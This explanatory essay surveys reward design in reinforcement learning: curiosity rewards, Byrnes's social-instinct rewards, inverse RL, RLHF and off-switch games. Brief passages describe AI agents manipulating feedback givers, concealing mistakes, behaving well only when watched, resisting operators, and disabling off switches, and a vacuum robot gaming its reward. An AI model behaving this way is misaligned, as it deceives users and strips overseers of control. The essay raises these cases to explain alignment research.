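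Her satisfaction is also a proxy. Easy lessons and generous praise might raise it faster than good teaching would. In the second month she can say whether she is enjoying the course, but she can only guess whether she will follow the conversation in Seville. That guess is close to the prejudgement that Silver and Sutton wanted to avoid. Her report after the first dinner would be grounded, but the course would be over by then, so it would mostly help later students. Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, raises the harsher objection that a capable agent could learn to manipulate the person whose feedback is meant to correct it.

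### Ineffable Intelligence and Oak Lab

Silver and Sutton have each since started a company to pursue learning from experience. Silver left Google DeepMind in January 2026 to lead Ineffable Intelligence in London. *Ineffable Intelligence adds six ‘cofounders,’ hiring veterans from Google DeepMind* (Kahn, 2026) reports that the company raised 1.1 billion dollars in April and aims to reach superintelligence through reinforcement learning. Its head of reinforcement learning, Junhyuk Oh, was among the first to use AI to discover new reinforcement learning algorithms. Better algorithms could help an agent learn more from a given reward, but they would not determine what the reward should be.

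Huang and Lin, investors in the company, describe its plan in *Partnering with Ineffable Intelligence*. They write that the agent will have no pretraining and no human data, and will learn from the consequences of its actions "in a world built to teach it". They hope such a system will rediscover language, science and mathematics and then go further. The British government's fund Sovereign AI (2026) has also invested, and gives the company access to the country's largest AI supercomputers.

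Huang and Lin's main technical evidence is AlphaGo Zero, a version of AlphaGo that learned without human games. They report that its Elo rating, a measure of playing strength, rose from about 3,700 to over 5,000. By the usual formula, a player rated 1,300 points lower can expect to win roughly one game in 1,800. AlphaGo Zero also had a better network design, so the lack of human games does not explain the whole gain. Go already has a good reward, winning the game, so the result is evidence about learning from such a reward and helps little with finding one.

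Leaving out human data makes the Spanish example harder. In the two-level scheme, the user states a goal in ordinary language and the reward network has to interpret it. A system that starts without human text cannot do this until it has learned the language, and a language it invents in a purpose-built world would not be Spanish unless that world contains Spanish speakers. The system would also face the corridor problem from the beginning. The world could include easier early tasks, as a reverse curriculum does, but someone would have to design them and their rewards. Huang and Lin do not say what the agent's world will reward.

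Sutton founded Oak Lab in July 2026 with Khurram Javed, his former student. Constantin (2026), in *Richard Sutton leaves Carmack to start his own AI lab*, quotes his view that current deep learning methods are "weak and inefficient" and need "fundamentally new ideas". In an interview for Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, Sutton called having a goal "a central part of the mind". His emphasis, though, is on learning that never stops. He and Javed argue that the world is far more complex than any agent or simulator, so whatever an agent learns will be an approximation that needs constant updating.

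A tutor built this way could adjust to the Spanish learner as she improved or became discouraged, instead of relying on what it had learned before it began teaching her. To do that, its neural network must learn new material without losing old skills. Losing them is known as *catastrophic forgetting*. Sutton calls this problem "totally curable" with the ideas behind continual backprop, an algorithm that resets a small share of little-used units during training so that the network can keep learning. Oak Lab aims to build a system with a trillion adjustable numbers that runs on 20 watts, about as much power as a human brain uses.

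The reward itself gets less attention. *The Alberta Plan for AI Research* (2022), an earlier statement of this approach, describes long-lived agents that learn to predict and control the signals they receive, above all "a distinguished scalar signal called reward". The agent takes that signal as given. In OaK, an architecture Sutton has outlined, the agent also sets itself subproblems based on the features of its experience that it ranks highest, and learns skills for solving them. These skills could shorten the path to a rare reward, much as Wayfarer's did in Montezuma's Revenge. But the subproblems are meant to help the agent pursue its main reward, so they cannot correct a bad reward.

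The two companies may also disagree about simulation. If Ineffable's purpose-built world is simulated, Sutton and Javed's argument suggests that an agent could master it and still be unprepared for the real world. Silver and Sutton noted in 2025 that earlier reinforcement learning had not progressed from closed problems with precisely defined rewards to open-ended ones.

### The safety argument

Silver and Sutton accept that learning from experience will increase some risks. An agent that acts on its own for months gives people fewer chances to step in, and one that comes to think less like a human may be harder to understand. But they also see safety benefits.

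An agent that keeps learning can notice when its surroundings change or its behaviour causes distress, and adjust, where a fixed system might carry on as before. In the Spanish example, an assistant that sees its student cancelling lessons could ease off before she complains. This assumes that the agent has a reason to respond to her distress. If its reward depends only on her quiz scores, the cancellations matter only so far as they affect those scores.

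The reward function can also change. Silver and Sutton discuss the philosopher Nick Bostrom's example of a machine that maximises paperclip production. In their scheme, signs of human concern would lead to a revised reward before the machine used up the Earth's resources. They compare this to how people set goals for one another and change them when someone games the system, and they concede that, as with people, "there is no guarantee of perfect alignment".

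This gives less protection when the harm is slow to appear or cannot be undone. A month of dull drills is easy to correct. But if a health assistant improved its user's sleep and heart rate by discouraging her from seeing a doctor, all the signals might look good until she became seriously ill.

Finally, they argue that the time physical experiments take may limit how fast AI improves itself. A new drug needs real trials even if an AI system designs it in an afternoon. But slow experiments also delay the feedback that people would use to correct the reward, as the Spanish learner's six-month course does. The limit is also weakest in mathematics and programming, where an agent can test its work on a computer. AlphaProof, for example, needed no physical experiments to check its hundred million proofs.

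## The view that motives must be built into the learner

Few rewards are as sparse as evolutionary success. An animal may live for years before it has offspring, and many animals never have any. An animal that learned only from having offspring would get no guidance on finding food or avoiding predators until it was too late. According to an essay in the magazine Asterisk, evolution instead built "an intricate scaffold of intermediate rewards". Food tastes good, injuries hurt and play is fun, and an animal can learn from each of these within a day.

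Some researchers conclude that artificial agents need inner rewards too, and that choosing them well is the designer's main task. "Reward is Enough" takes for granted that its squirrel has one such reward, relief from hunger.

Other inner rewards have little to do with bodily needs. In *Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning*, Singh, Lewis and colleagues describe hungry rats that explored unfamiliar spaces instead of eating, and monkeys that pressed a bar for a chance to look out of a window. Evolution seems to have made exploring rewarding in itself, rather than leaving animals to learn to like it because it leads to food. Children explore very soon after birth, before they have had much time to associate exploring with food. Exploring also keeps its appeal when no food follows, whereas a learned association normally fades.

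### A search through thousands of rewards

Singh, Lewis and Barto (2009), in *Where Do Rewards Come From?*, tested this idea on simulated animals. They kept two quantities apart. *Fitness*, written F, scores a whole life from the outside, as evolution does. The reward is what the animal learns from while it is alive. They defined the *optimal reward* as the one that leads to the highest fitness on average:

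r* = arg max E[F(h)], taken over all candidate rewards r

Here h is the full history of one agent learning from reward r in an environment drawn at random, and E is the average over many such histories. The optimal reward depends on the learner as well as on the environment, since a slow learner may need more help than a fast one. The candidates include a reward that copies fitness, so the best candidate can never do worse than it.

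Their first simulated world was a grid of 36 squares with food in one corner and water in another. Each step without hunger added 1 to the agent's fitness, and drinking added nothing. But a thirsty agent could not eat, and after a drink it had a 10% chance of becoming thirsty again at every step. Two corners are at least five moves apart, so it had at most a 59% chance (0.9⁵) of reaching the food while it could still eat. It had to keep going back and forth between food and water for its whole life of 75,000 steps.

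Singh and his co-authors tried 3,240 reward functions. The best one assigned these values:

| | Thirsty | Not thirsty |
|---|---|---|
| Hungry | −0.05 | −0.01 |
| Not hungry | 1.0 | 0.5 |

The agent is hungry nearly all the time, so the top row matters most. In that row, the reward is 0.04 lower per step when the agent is thirsty, although thirst has no direct effect on fitness. An agent rewarded only for eating could in principle learn that water is useful, but the benefit of a drink comes several steps later. With the thirst penalty, drinking improves the reward at once. Every reward function that beat the best eating-only reward penalised thirst, but the size of the penalty mattered, because some reward functions made quenching thirst so attractive that the agents seldom ate.

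In a second world, food was inside boxes and escaped unless the agent ate it immediately after opening the lid. In one version, the boxes stayed empty for the first 10,000 steps of a 20,000-step life. The best of 54,000 reward functions made opening a box mildly rewarding, so the agent spent the first half of its life opening empty boxes. When the food appeared, this agent was already skilled at getting it, while an agent rewarded only for eating had to start learning then.

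In the follow-up paper by Singh and colleagues, a simulated bird looks for worms at the ends of three short corridors. Whenever it eats one, another appears at the end of a different corridor, and the bird cannot see a worm until it is on the same square. The bird plans with a model that wrongly predicts worms where the bird has found them before. When rewarded only for eating, the bird got stuck and ate about 1.1 worms in 10,000 steps, while a bird that moved at random ate 61. The best reward gave a weight of 0.147 to eating and 0.989 to doing something the bird had not done recently in that place. With this reward, the bird ate 409 worms.

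The experiments use tiny worlds, and the researchers picked the features that a reward could depend on, including the one that saved the bird. Still, the experiments show fairly clearly that copying the designer's objective into the agent can be a poor way of achieving it. They do not show where that objective should come from. In *Strong Mitigation*, Bratman, Singh and colleagues describe the set-up as one in which a designer who already has an objective chooses a different reward to guide the agent. For the Spanish assistant, someone would still have to define and measure ease at a dinner table in Seville.

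The search also requires 10.8 million lives, because it tests 54,000 rewards on 200 lives each. Running that many was possible for evolution and is manageable on a small grid, but not with six-month Spanish courses.

### Curiosity and the noisy television

Designers who cannot search millions of lives can instead pick an inner reward that seems useful almost everywhere. The most popular choice is curiosity, which Jürgen Schmidhuber turned into a reward in 1991. In the version that Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018), in *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning*, tested, the reward is the agent's error in predicting what it will see next:

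rₜ = ‖f(xₜ, aₜ) − φ(xₜ₊₁)‖²

Here xₜ is the current screen, aₜ is the agent's action, and φ turns a screen into a short list of numbers. The network f predicts the next screen's list. If it predicts (0.2, 0.9) and the result is (0.5, 0.5), the reward is 0.3² + 0.4², or 0.25. The network trains on every screen, so a familiar event soon brings almost no reward and the agent earns more by exploring elsewhere. In the corridor of 20 rooms, each new room would bring some reward, so the agent could start learning long before it reached the end.

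Burda and his co-authors ran agents on 54 simulated tasks with curiosity as the only reward. In about three-quarters of the Atari games, the better of their two main versions outscored random play, although the agents never received the score. Losing a life sends the player back to the familiar start of the game, so the agents learned to stay alive. Two curious agents playing Pong against each other rallied for so long that the game software malfunctioned.

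This success is probably partly due to game designers, who place new sights along the route to winning, so a player who looks for novelty tends to make progress. In a few games, including Ice Hockey, curious agents could do worse than random ones. Offices and hospitals are not designed to put interesting things next to useful ones.

Curiosity also helped when combined with a sparse reward. In a maze of nine rooms, an agent rewarded only for reaching the goal never found it, while an agent with an added curiosity reward usually learned to reach it on every attempt. The researchers then put a television in the maze and gave the agent an action that switched it to a random channel. Learning slowed drastically, though some runs eventually found the goal.

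An agent rewarded for its prediction errors can get stuck watching random noise, which is known as the *noisy TV problem*. If a screen shows 0 or 1 with equal probability, the best possible prediction is 0.5, and the squared error is 0.25 however long the agent watches. The reward from anything the agent can learn to predict shrinks as it learns. A Spanish tutor rewarded this way might prefer a student who types at random to one who is making steady progress.

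An early remedy was to reward improvement in prediction rather than prediction error, as *How to Stay Curious while Avoiding Noisy TVs using Aleatoric Uncertainty Estimation* (2021) recounts. Random noise then brings no lasting reward, because predictions of it never improve. But measuring improvement in large networks takes a lot of computation, and researchers are still looking for ways to reduce it. *Curiosity-Critic* (2026) proposes one and tests it on a grid where half the squares show 200 random bits. It compares the method with two of Schmidhuber's formulas from 1991. One left the average error on the predictable squares at 7.1, about the level that pure noise produces, and the other reduced it to 2.9.

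### Predicting a random network

Random network distillation (RND), the method that did unusually well on Montezuma's Revenge in 2018, changes what the agent has to predict. Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018), in *Exploration by Random Network Distillation*, use two neural networks. The first has random settings that never change, and turns each screen into a list of arbitrary numbers. The second learns to produce the same numbers for the screens the agent has seen. The reward is the difference between their outputs.

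The numbers are arbitrary but fixed for a given screen. The second network makes large errors on screens unlike any it has trained on, so the error works as a measure of novelty. With the television that shows 0 or 1, both pictures soon become familiar and the reward fades, because the network never has to predict which will come next. A television with an endless supply of new pictures could still keep rewarding the agent.

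In the comparison with ordinary curiosity, an agent rewarded for errors in predicting the next screen of Montezuma's Revenge ran into an unplanned case of the noisy television problem. The simulator sometimes repeated the agent's last action, so at the boundary between two rooms the agent could never predict which room it would end up in, and it kept crossing back and forth. The RND agent did not get stuck this way. Without any reward from the game, it found 21 of the first level's 24 rooms in one run.

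Once the RND agent had collected all the points it could reliably get, though, it often spent its time jumping back and forth over a moving skull. Burda and his co-authors suggest that dangerous moments may have stayed novel because they are hard to reach, so the agent had seen them less often than safe ones. The agent was also poor at long-range planning. The first level has four keys and six doors, and any key opens any door but works only once. The player must save two keys for the last two doors, but the novelty reward for doing so was too weak to outweigh the immediate points for opening the nearer ones. *Exploration and Anti-Exploration with Distributional Random Network Distillation* (2024) adds that the novelty reward is uneven from the start, because the outputs of the two random networks happen to differ more for some screens than others.

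### Control and novelty without an objective

*Empowerment* rewards an agent for how much control it has over what happens next. Formally, it is the largest amount of information that the agent's next few actions can carry about the state they lead to. If each action has only one possible result, this is the base-2 logarithm of the number of states the agent could reach. In the corridor, an agent facing two doors can choose between two outcomes, so its empowerment one step ahead is 1 bit. In a cupboard it has only one possible future and an empowerment of 0, so it has a reason to avoid cupboards before it has ever reached the end. The agent gets no reward from a random television because it can't control what appears. But an agent that values its options for their own sake would also have a reason to resist anyone who might limit them, including its operators.

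Joel Lehman and Kenneth Stanley went further with *novelty search*, which drops the objective. It comes from evolutionary computing, where a program produces many variants of a behaviour and keeps some to vary again. The program normally keeps the variants closest to the goal, but in novelty search it keeps those whose results differ most from earlier ones. This difference is usually measured as the distance to the most similar earlier results.

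Novelty search ignores the goal because progress towards it can be misleading. Suppose robots start two metres from an exit, behind a wall, and the only way out first leads ten metres in the opposite direction. A search that rewards closeness to the exit keeps the robots that press against the wall. Novelty search soon runs out of new places near the wall and favours robots that end up elsewhere, some of which find the way round. The Spanish learner could face the same problem if speaking freely lowered her quiz scores for a month before raising them.

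Novelty search still needs someone to decide what counts as different. If the designers compared robots by their final position, a robot that stopped in a new place would count as novel, but one that spun round in a familiar place would not. In a world with many more dimensions than a maze, most new behaviour is useless, and the search may never find the useful behaviour.

### Help with exploring, or something to care about

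Designers use inner rewards for two different purposes. One is to help an agent find a reward it would otherwise miss. The curiosity reward did this in the nine-room maze, and the designers could have removed it once the agent knew the way to the goal. Ideally, an inner reward used this way has no lasting effect on the agent's behaviour.

*BAMDP Shaping* (2024) describes a way to get close to this without choosing a moment to remove the reward. The agent is rewarded for the change in its prediction error instead of the error itself. Suppose the error is 50 in front of the television and 1 elsewhere. Ignoring discounting, the agent gets a reward of 49 for turning towards the screen, 0 for watching it and −49 for looking away, so it gains nothing overall by stopping to watch.

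The other purpose is to give the agent a lasting motive. The bird in the worm experiment needed its preference for unvisited places all its life because its faulty model never improved enough to make that preference unnecessary. Singh and colleagues stress that this differs from temporary help, which cannot make up for a permanent limitation. Animals also keep their inner rewards, such as the pleasure of food, for life.

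A poorly chosen temporary reward may waste training time, but a poorly chosen lasting one becomes part of what the agent wants. An assistant that was curious only during training might discover unusual ways to teach Spanish, but one that stayed curious might keep trying unusual methods on a student who needed to revise for tomorrow's exam. If designers could choose lasting motives well, however, they might be able to build an agent that wanted its student to succeed.

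### Byrnes's search for a reward that produces kindness

Steven Byrnes, a physicist by training who works on AI safety at the Astera Institute, has turned this second possibility into a research programme. In *We need a field of Reward Function Design*, he complains that a 300-page reinforcement learning textbook has a few paragraphs on what the reward should be, and the rest is on how to maximise it. He thinks neuroscience has the same imbalance.

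Byrnes divides the brain into two parts. The *learning subsystem*, which includes the cortex, starts with almost no knowledge and learns throughout life. The *steering subsystem*, mainly the hypothalamus and brainstem, contains evolved instincts encoded in the genes and produces the rewards that train the learning subsystem. In his account, hunger and pain come from the steering subsystem, and friendship and the desire for justice come from it indirectly.

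*New version of “Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety”* argues that kindness cannot come from learning alone. If the reward were always 0, MuZero, a successor to AlphaZero, would make random moves forever, and it "won't start fighting for justice". On this view, something has to make other people's welfare matter to the learner, and in humans that is a set of social instincts.

He therefore takes people as proof that a suitable reward function exists, because the human one leads to compassion and respect for norms, "at least, sometimes". In *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives*, he adds that if people can bring about a good future, then sufficiently human-like AI systems probably can too, and if people cannot, the future is bleak in any case.

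The argument makes it reasonable to look for such a reward, but it doesn't show how human instincts would work in a mind that could copy itself or outthink everyone around it. People have those instincts along with human bodies, long childhoods and neighbours of roughly equal strength. Many are kind under those conditions, and some are cruel.

### Rewards that depend on thoughts

The social instincts raise a technical puzzle that Byrnes takes up in *Neuroscience of human social instincts* (2026). Genes cannot contain a detector for "my friend Anna is unhappy", because a baby's brain has no concept of Anna yet. Yet an adult can feel bad on merely remembering that she is. In *Reward Function Design*, a companion to his earlier essay, Byrnes suggests how this could happen:

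1. Inborn circuits in the brainstem respond to simple signs of a person, such as a face, a voice or a touch.
2. While these circuits are active, another part of the brain learns which patterns of thought go with the presence of a person.
3. When nobody is there, this part stops learning but keeps working. If a thought about an absent friend resembles what it has learned, it triggers a real reward or punishment.

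The pause in learning is essential. If the circuit kept training while a person was alone, it would learn that thoughts about absent people come with no face or voice. It would then stop responding to those thoughts, and the person would feel compassion for others only in their presence.

Byrnes uses this to separate two kinds of reward function. A *behaviourist* reward depends only on what an agent visibly does and on the state of the world. A *non-behaviourist* reward also depends on what is happening inside the agent. Curiosity is non-behaviourist, because two agents that see the same screen get different rewards if only one expected it. Pride is a human example. Byrnes thinks people feel a small reward whenever they imagine someone they admire approving of them, perhaps thousands of times a day.

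Suppose the Spanish assistant realises overnight that it taught its student a rude word as a polite one. She was delighted with the lesson and has not noticed the mistake. Under a behaviourist reward, the mistake counts against the assistant only if she finds out, so it could do better by keeping quiet than by telling her. If the reward instead responded to the thought of her embarrassment in Seville, the assistant would find the realisation itself unpleasant and feel relief on correcting the word.

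Byrnes believes that behaviourist rewards will eventually produce agents that behave well only when they might get caught. But if rewards depend on an agent's thoughts, the agent could learn to avoid discomfort by not thinking about another person's suffering, as people sometimes do.

### Disputed neuroscience and unwritten code

Byrnes admits that much of the neuroscience is uncertain. Evolutionary psychologists such as Steven Pinker would probably reject the claim that the cortex learns from scratch, because they think it contains specialised modules at birth. Byrnes calls even the idea that the brain uses reinforcement learning controversial, and says the answer depends largely on how broadly people define the term.

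Some evidence supports his theory. The essay in Asterisk cites a 2023 study that found a disproportionate number of the mouse brain's cell types in the hypothalamus, midbrain and brainstem, where his theory puts most of the inborn instructions. It also describes young songbirds whose dopamine neurons, which carry reward signals, respond to how closely a note matches the bird's memory of its tutor's song, so the reward depends on something inside the bird. But the essay calls the theory "far from validated in its details". The distinction between the two kinds of reward could still be useful to AI designers even if the anatomy is wrong.

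Another objection is that upbringing may matter more than instincts. If children learn kindness from the people around them, developers might do better to give an AI system a good education than a special reward function. Byrnes replies that parents shape a child's behaviour most while the child lives at home. Children who grow up and move to a distant city often settle into habits that suit them better, and he expects an AI system that never stops learning to do the same. He thinks its character will depend in the long run mainly on its reward function and on what the world rewards.

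The most serious difficulty is that nobody knows how to write the reward function. Byrnes says so, and his essays offer ways of thinking about the problem rather than code. An automated search like Singh's would not easily find the function, even with unlimited computing power. It would need to score how much each agent cared about people, and if that score were based on behaviour, the search could just as well select agents that were good at seeming to care.

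Even a well-designed reward might fail once a capable agent starts maximising it, because any single number will have errors that a strong optimiser can find. Byrnes largely accepts this. He worries that training can fit an agent's desires to its reward too closely, so that an agent rewarded for human approval might learn to force people to approve. In *Perils of under- vs over-sculpting AGI desires*, he explores one response, which is to stop updating some desires at a certain point, as the compassion circuit does when nobody is present. But desires that stop changing early may not extend sensibly to new situations, and he has no neat solution to this trade-off.

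Byrnes also questions whether a learner must have only one reward signal. In *Reward Is Not Enough*, his 2021 reply to Silver and his co-authors, he returns to songbirds. A bird needs a higher reward for singing well to improve, but it also needs practice to be more rewarding when it sings badly, or it will give up and look for food. One signal cannot do both, and Byrnes reports that the bird's brain sends different signals to the part that controls the song and the part that decides whether to practise.

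An AI system could have a similar division, with one reward for designing a better solar panel and a separate reward for describing the work honestly to its operators. The part that chose the words would then have nothing to gain from making the panel look good. Byrnes has no specific plan for building such a system, and he warns that its parts might learn to deceive one another.

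## The view that the objective should be inferred from people

Byrnes hopes somebody will eventually write a reward function that produces kindness. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, thinks designers should stop trying to write the objective themselves. He thinks an AI system should aim to give people what they want, start out unsure what that is, and learn it from what people do and say. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016), which Russell co-wrote, ends by calling for machines that start without a fixed purpose and can be proved to arrive at the right one as they learn.

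The case for inferring the objective from people starts with how often hand-written reward functions go wrong. If designers reward a vacuum robot for each bit of dirt it cleans up, its best policy is to dump the dirt and clean it up again. According to *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022), even fitting a peg into a hole takes a fairly complicated reward function when the robot has only camera images. Most tasks that involve people are much harder to describe.

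### What a person's behaviour reveals

Ordinary reinforcement learning starts with a reward function and looks for behaviour that earns a high return, whereas *inverse reinforcement learning* starts with behaviour and looks for a reward function that would explain it. Andrew Ng and Russell published methods for this in 2000, in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*.

Suppose the Spanish learner spends every train journey on flashcards, although she could listen to a podcast. If she is choosing as well as she can, the flashcards must be worth at least as much to her as the podcast. Values of 1 for the flashcards and 0 for the podcast fit this, and so do 10 and 9. Values of 0 and 0 fit too, and would fit anything else she did, because no choice is a mistake when every reward is zero.

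More journeys of the same kind would not settle the matter. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch point out in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* that the ambiguity remains even for an observer who knows the best behaviour perfectly. According to The Gradient's *Learning from humans*, Ng and Russell dealt with it by preferring simple rewards that are zero in all but a few states. This rule picks out an answer, but the simplest answer may not be the right one. She may be revising for the exam, or she may find Spanish podcasts too fast, and the two explanations call for different lessons.

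### Allowing for mistakes

People also make mistakes, so an agent that learns from them needs some model of how they err. A common one assumes that people usually choose the better option, and do so more reliably when the difference is large. For two options whose values differ by g, the probability of choosing the better one is

P = 1 / (1 + e^(−βg))

where β describes how reliable the person is. At β = 0 she chooses at random, and at a very high β she almost never makes a mistake.

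With this model, her lapses help the observer estimate how strongly she prefers flashcards, which perfectly consistent choices would not. If she picks flashcards on 73 journeys out of 100, βg is about 1. But the estimate of the gap g still depends on β. If β is 1, the gap is 1, and if β is 0.5, the gap is 2. If β is −1, she prefers podcasts but tends to choose what she likes less. This describes a person with a bad habit fairly well, and her choices alone cannot rule it out.

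Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tested how much this assumption matters, using a simulated robot that watched a person's route across a grid and then acted on what it learned. The robot did best when it modelled the person as good but fallible. It learned nothing from the route when it modelled the person as acting at random. It also did worse when it modelled the person as perfect, because many different rewards have the same best route.

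### Learning from comparisons

Inferring an objective by watching people works only for tasks they can do. But someone who cannot do a backflip, or make a robot do one, can still recognise a good one. A person can therefore compare two attempts, and a *reward model* can learn to predict which one they will prefer.

The usual formula, known as the *Bradley–Terry model*, has the same shape as the one above. If the reward model gives attempt A a score of a and attempt B a score of b, the predicted chance that a person prefers A is

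P(A over B) = eᵃ / (eᵃ + eᵇ) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(a − b)))

Equal scores give a probability of 50%. A gap of 1 gives 73%, and a gap of 2 gives 88%. The probability depends only on the gap, so adding 100 to every score would not change it.

Training adjusts the scores to make the answers people gave more probable. Suppose the model scores one Spanish lesson 2 points above another. If the rater agrees, the penalty is −ln 0.88, or 0.13, and the scores hardly change. If the rater prefers the other lesson, the penalty is −ln 0.12, or 2.13, and the scores change much more.

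Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, made this practical for large neural networks. Their system ran three processes at once. An agent practised to increase its score from a reward model. People compared pairs of one- to two-second clips of the agent's behaviour, usually answering within five seconds. The reward model trained on their answers, and the agent practised against the improved model.

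Agents trained on 700 comparisons per task did nearly as well on eight simulated robotics tasks as agents trained on the true reward. Results were more mixed on seven Atari games, with 5,500 comparisons per game. A simulated one-legged robot learned to do backflips, for which no reward function existed, from about 900 comparisons collected in under an hour.

The method also helps with sparse rewards. The reward model scores every step, so the agent gets frequent feedback even if it never completes the task. In the driving game Enduro, an agent exploring at random rarely overtakes another car. The raters favoured clips in which the agent made any progress towards overtaking, and it learned more from their choices than a standard algorithm did from the game's own score.

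Developers later applied the same idea to chatbots. People compare two replies to the same conversation, a reward model learns their preferences, and reinforcement learning trains the chatbot to write replies that score well. This is called *reinforcement learning from human feedback*, or RLHF. *AssistanceZero* (Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues, 2025) describes RLHF, combined with pretraining and imitation of good answers, as the dominant way to train general assistants. Some developers now have a model make some of the comparisons, using written principles.

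### A reward that only the person knows

Whereas RLHF uses people as a source of scores, an *assistance game* treats the person as another player. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues introduced the idea under the name "cooperative inverse reinforcement learning". The person and the machine act in the same environment and receive the same reward, but only the person knows what the reward depends on, so the machine has to infer this as they act.

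Sharing a person's reward is different from copying it. A robot that watches someone make coffee in the morning should learn that she wants coffee, without coming to want coffee itself. The person also has a reason to teach, because if she makes coffee as efficiently as possible, the robot will not find out where she keeps the spare beans.

The 2016 paper shows this with paperclips and staples. A woman values each paperclip at θ and each staple at 1 − θ. She makes two items while the robot watches. The robot then makes either 90 items of one kind or 50 of each.

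Suppose θ is 0.49, so she likes staples slightly more. If she considered only her own output, she would make two staples, worth 1.02. The robot would conclude that she prefers staples and make 90 of them, worth 45.9. If she makes one of each instead, her own output is worth only 1.00, but the robot infers that her preference is weak and makes 50 of each, worth 50. She loses 0.02 on her own output and gains 4.1 from the robot's. The robot would misread her if it assumed she had simply made what she liked best, so it has to allow for the possibility that she is teaching.

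### An assistant that asks first

Uncertainty about the reward can also give a machine a reason to ask before it acts. Suppose the Spanish assistant could message the learner's mother-in-law to arrange a practice call. It estimates a 60% chance that the learner would welcome this, which has a value of 10, and a 40% chance that she would be mortified, which has a value of −12. Asking the learner first has a value of −1, because it interrupts her.

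| | She would welcome it (60%) | She would be mortified (40%) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arrange the call | 10 | −12 | 1.2 |
| Do nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Ask first | 9 | −1 | 5 |

Asking is best because her answer stops the assistant exactly when the call would be a mistake. If the assistant were 95% sure that she would welcome the call, arranging it would be worth 8.9 on average and asking 8.5, so it would go ahead without asking. At the original odds, it would also go ahead if she were so distracted that she gave the wrong answer 40% of the time, because asking would then be worth only about 0.7.

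*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) applies the same reasoning to whether a robot will let a person turn it off. The robot can act without consulting the person, switch itself off, or announce its plan and wait for her decision. If she always decides correctly, waiting is never worse than the other options, and it is strictly better if the robot thinks its plan could be either good or bad for her. This advantage disappears as the robot becomes certain which it is.

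A robot that is sure of the objective and thinks people make mistakes has a reason to disable its off switch. Sometimes people would want this. A driverless car taking a toddler to preschool, for example, should not let the child switch it off. But a robot that is confident and wrong about the objective would ignore a sensible adult for the same reason. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) proves that, when the human is imperfectly rational, a robot will leave its off switch alone only if it is uncertain about the objective.

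### Reading a written reward as evidence

Designers do write reward functions, and an agent can learn from these too. In *Inverse Reward Design*, Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017) treat a written reward as evidence about what its author wanted in the situations she had in mind. They assume that

P(written reward | true reward) ∝ e^(βJ)

where J is the average true return the agent would earn in the author's own test situations if it followed the written reward. A designer is therefore likely to write a reward that works well where she tests it. Her choice reveals little about anywhere else.

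In their example, a designer wants a robot to reach a target quickly and keep off the grass. Her test map has grass and dirt but no lava, so she never thinks about lava. The reward she writes works equally well on that map whether the true value of a lava square is −10, 0 or 10, so if those values seemed equally likely before seeing the reward, they still seem equally likely afterwards.

Now suppose a route over one lava square would save the robot 4 points' worth of time. The average value of lava is 0, so a robot that plans on averages takes that route. Its uncertainty protects it only if it can ask someone or is cautious. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues made it cautious by having it plan for the worst of the rewards it considered possible. Here the worst case is −10 + 4, or −6, so the robot goes round. In their simulations, this largely kept the robot out of the lava, though less reliably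 when it identified terrain using a classifier that hadn't been trained on lava.

But the robot would also avoid an unexpected pot of gold, for the same reason. A tutor this cautious might never try anything its developers had not tested. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues expected asking the designer follow-up questions to be the better solution.

### Tests in Minecraft and in the kitchen

For years, researchers could solve assistance games only in tiny worlds with around ten possible goals. Laidlaw and colleagues built one in the block-building game Minecraft with more than 10⁴⁰⁰ possible goals, each a different house a person might want to build. The assistant has to help without being shown which house the person has in mind.

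PPO, the standard algorithm that failed on Go-Explore's shelf task, also failed here. Early in training, most of the blocks it placed were wrong and brought a penalty, so it learned to build almost nothing. In AssistanceZero, one part of the neural network predicts the finished house and another predicts what the person will do next. A search like AlphaZero's uses both predictions to choose an action.

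The assistant also needs a realistic partner to train with. Simulated people who only maximised their reward built much faster than real people and were poor predictors of what real people would do. The most useful simulated partners combined planning with imitation of five people recorded over 18 sessions. Working with such a partner, the assistant built about a quarter of the house and reduced the number of actions the partner took from 245 to 179. Real participants rated its helpfulness at 3.1 out of 5, compared with 1.7 for an assistant trained to imitate an expert helper and 4.0 for the expert. When the assistant built the walls too high and the player broke one of the extra blocks, it removed the rest of them.

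*Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues, 2026) applied the approach to language models. Its program, REVOIR, has a model write several guesses about what the user wants and weigh them against the conversation. It then simulates how the user might answer a question and estimates how much that answer would improve its next action. It asks only if the improvement outweighs the burden of asking, as in the example of the practice call.

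One test of REVOIR used simulated cooking tasks in which the user had unstated preferences, such as for non-dairy milk. REVOIR satisfied 56 to 59% of the preferences when it had examples of other users. A model trained to ask clarifying questions satisfied 44% and asked about five times as many questions as REVOIR. In a separate question-answering test, REVOIR asked fewer questions when users could correct a wrong answer afterwards, which none of the other methods did.

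These users were simulated, but human annotators agreed with the simulated user on whether to accept an answer in 72 of 89 cases. REVOIR also looks only one question ahead, so it could miss a question that is useful because of the follow-up questions it leads to.

Greater reasoning ability alone does not seem to make models ask clarifying questions. When Nguyen-Hien and colleagues gave ordinary reasoning models more time to think, the models asked fewer questions, apparently because they spent the time improving their answers to their first interpretation. In *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026), models following ambiguous instructions to place pieces asked more when their guesses were more spread out, but the effect was weak. Developers can also train models to ask. *SpeakRL* (2025) describes rewards for asking at the right moment and for asking a useful question.

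### When people judge badly

All these methods assume that what people do or say is reasonably good evidence of what they want. That assumption fails when people cannot follow what they are judging. Christiano and colleagues' agent never got past the first level of the Atari game Qbert with human raters, possibly because the short clips were confusing. Their reward model did allow for occasional slips, by assuming that people answer at random 10% of the time.

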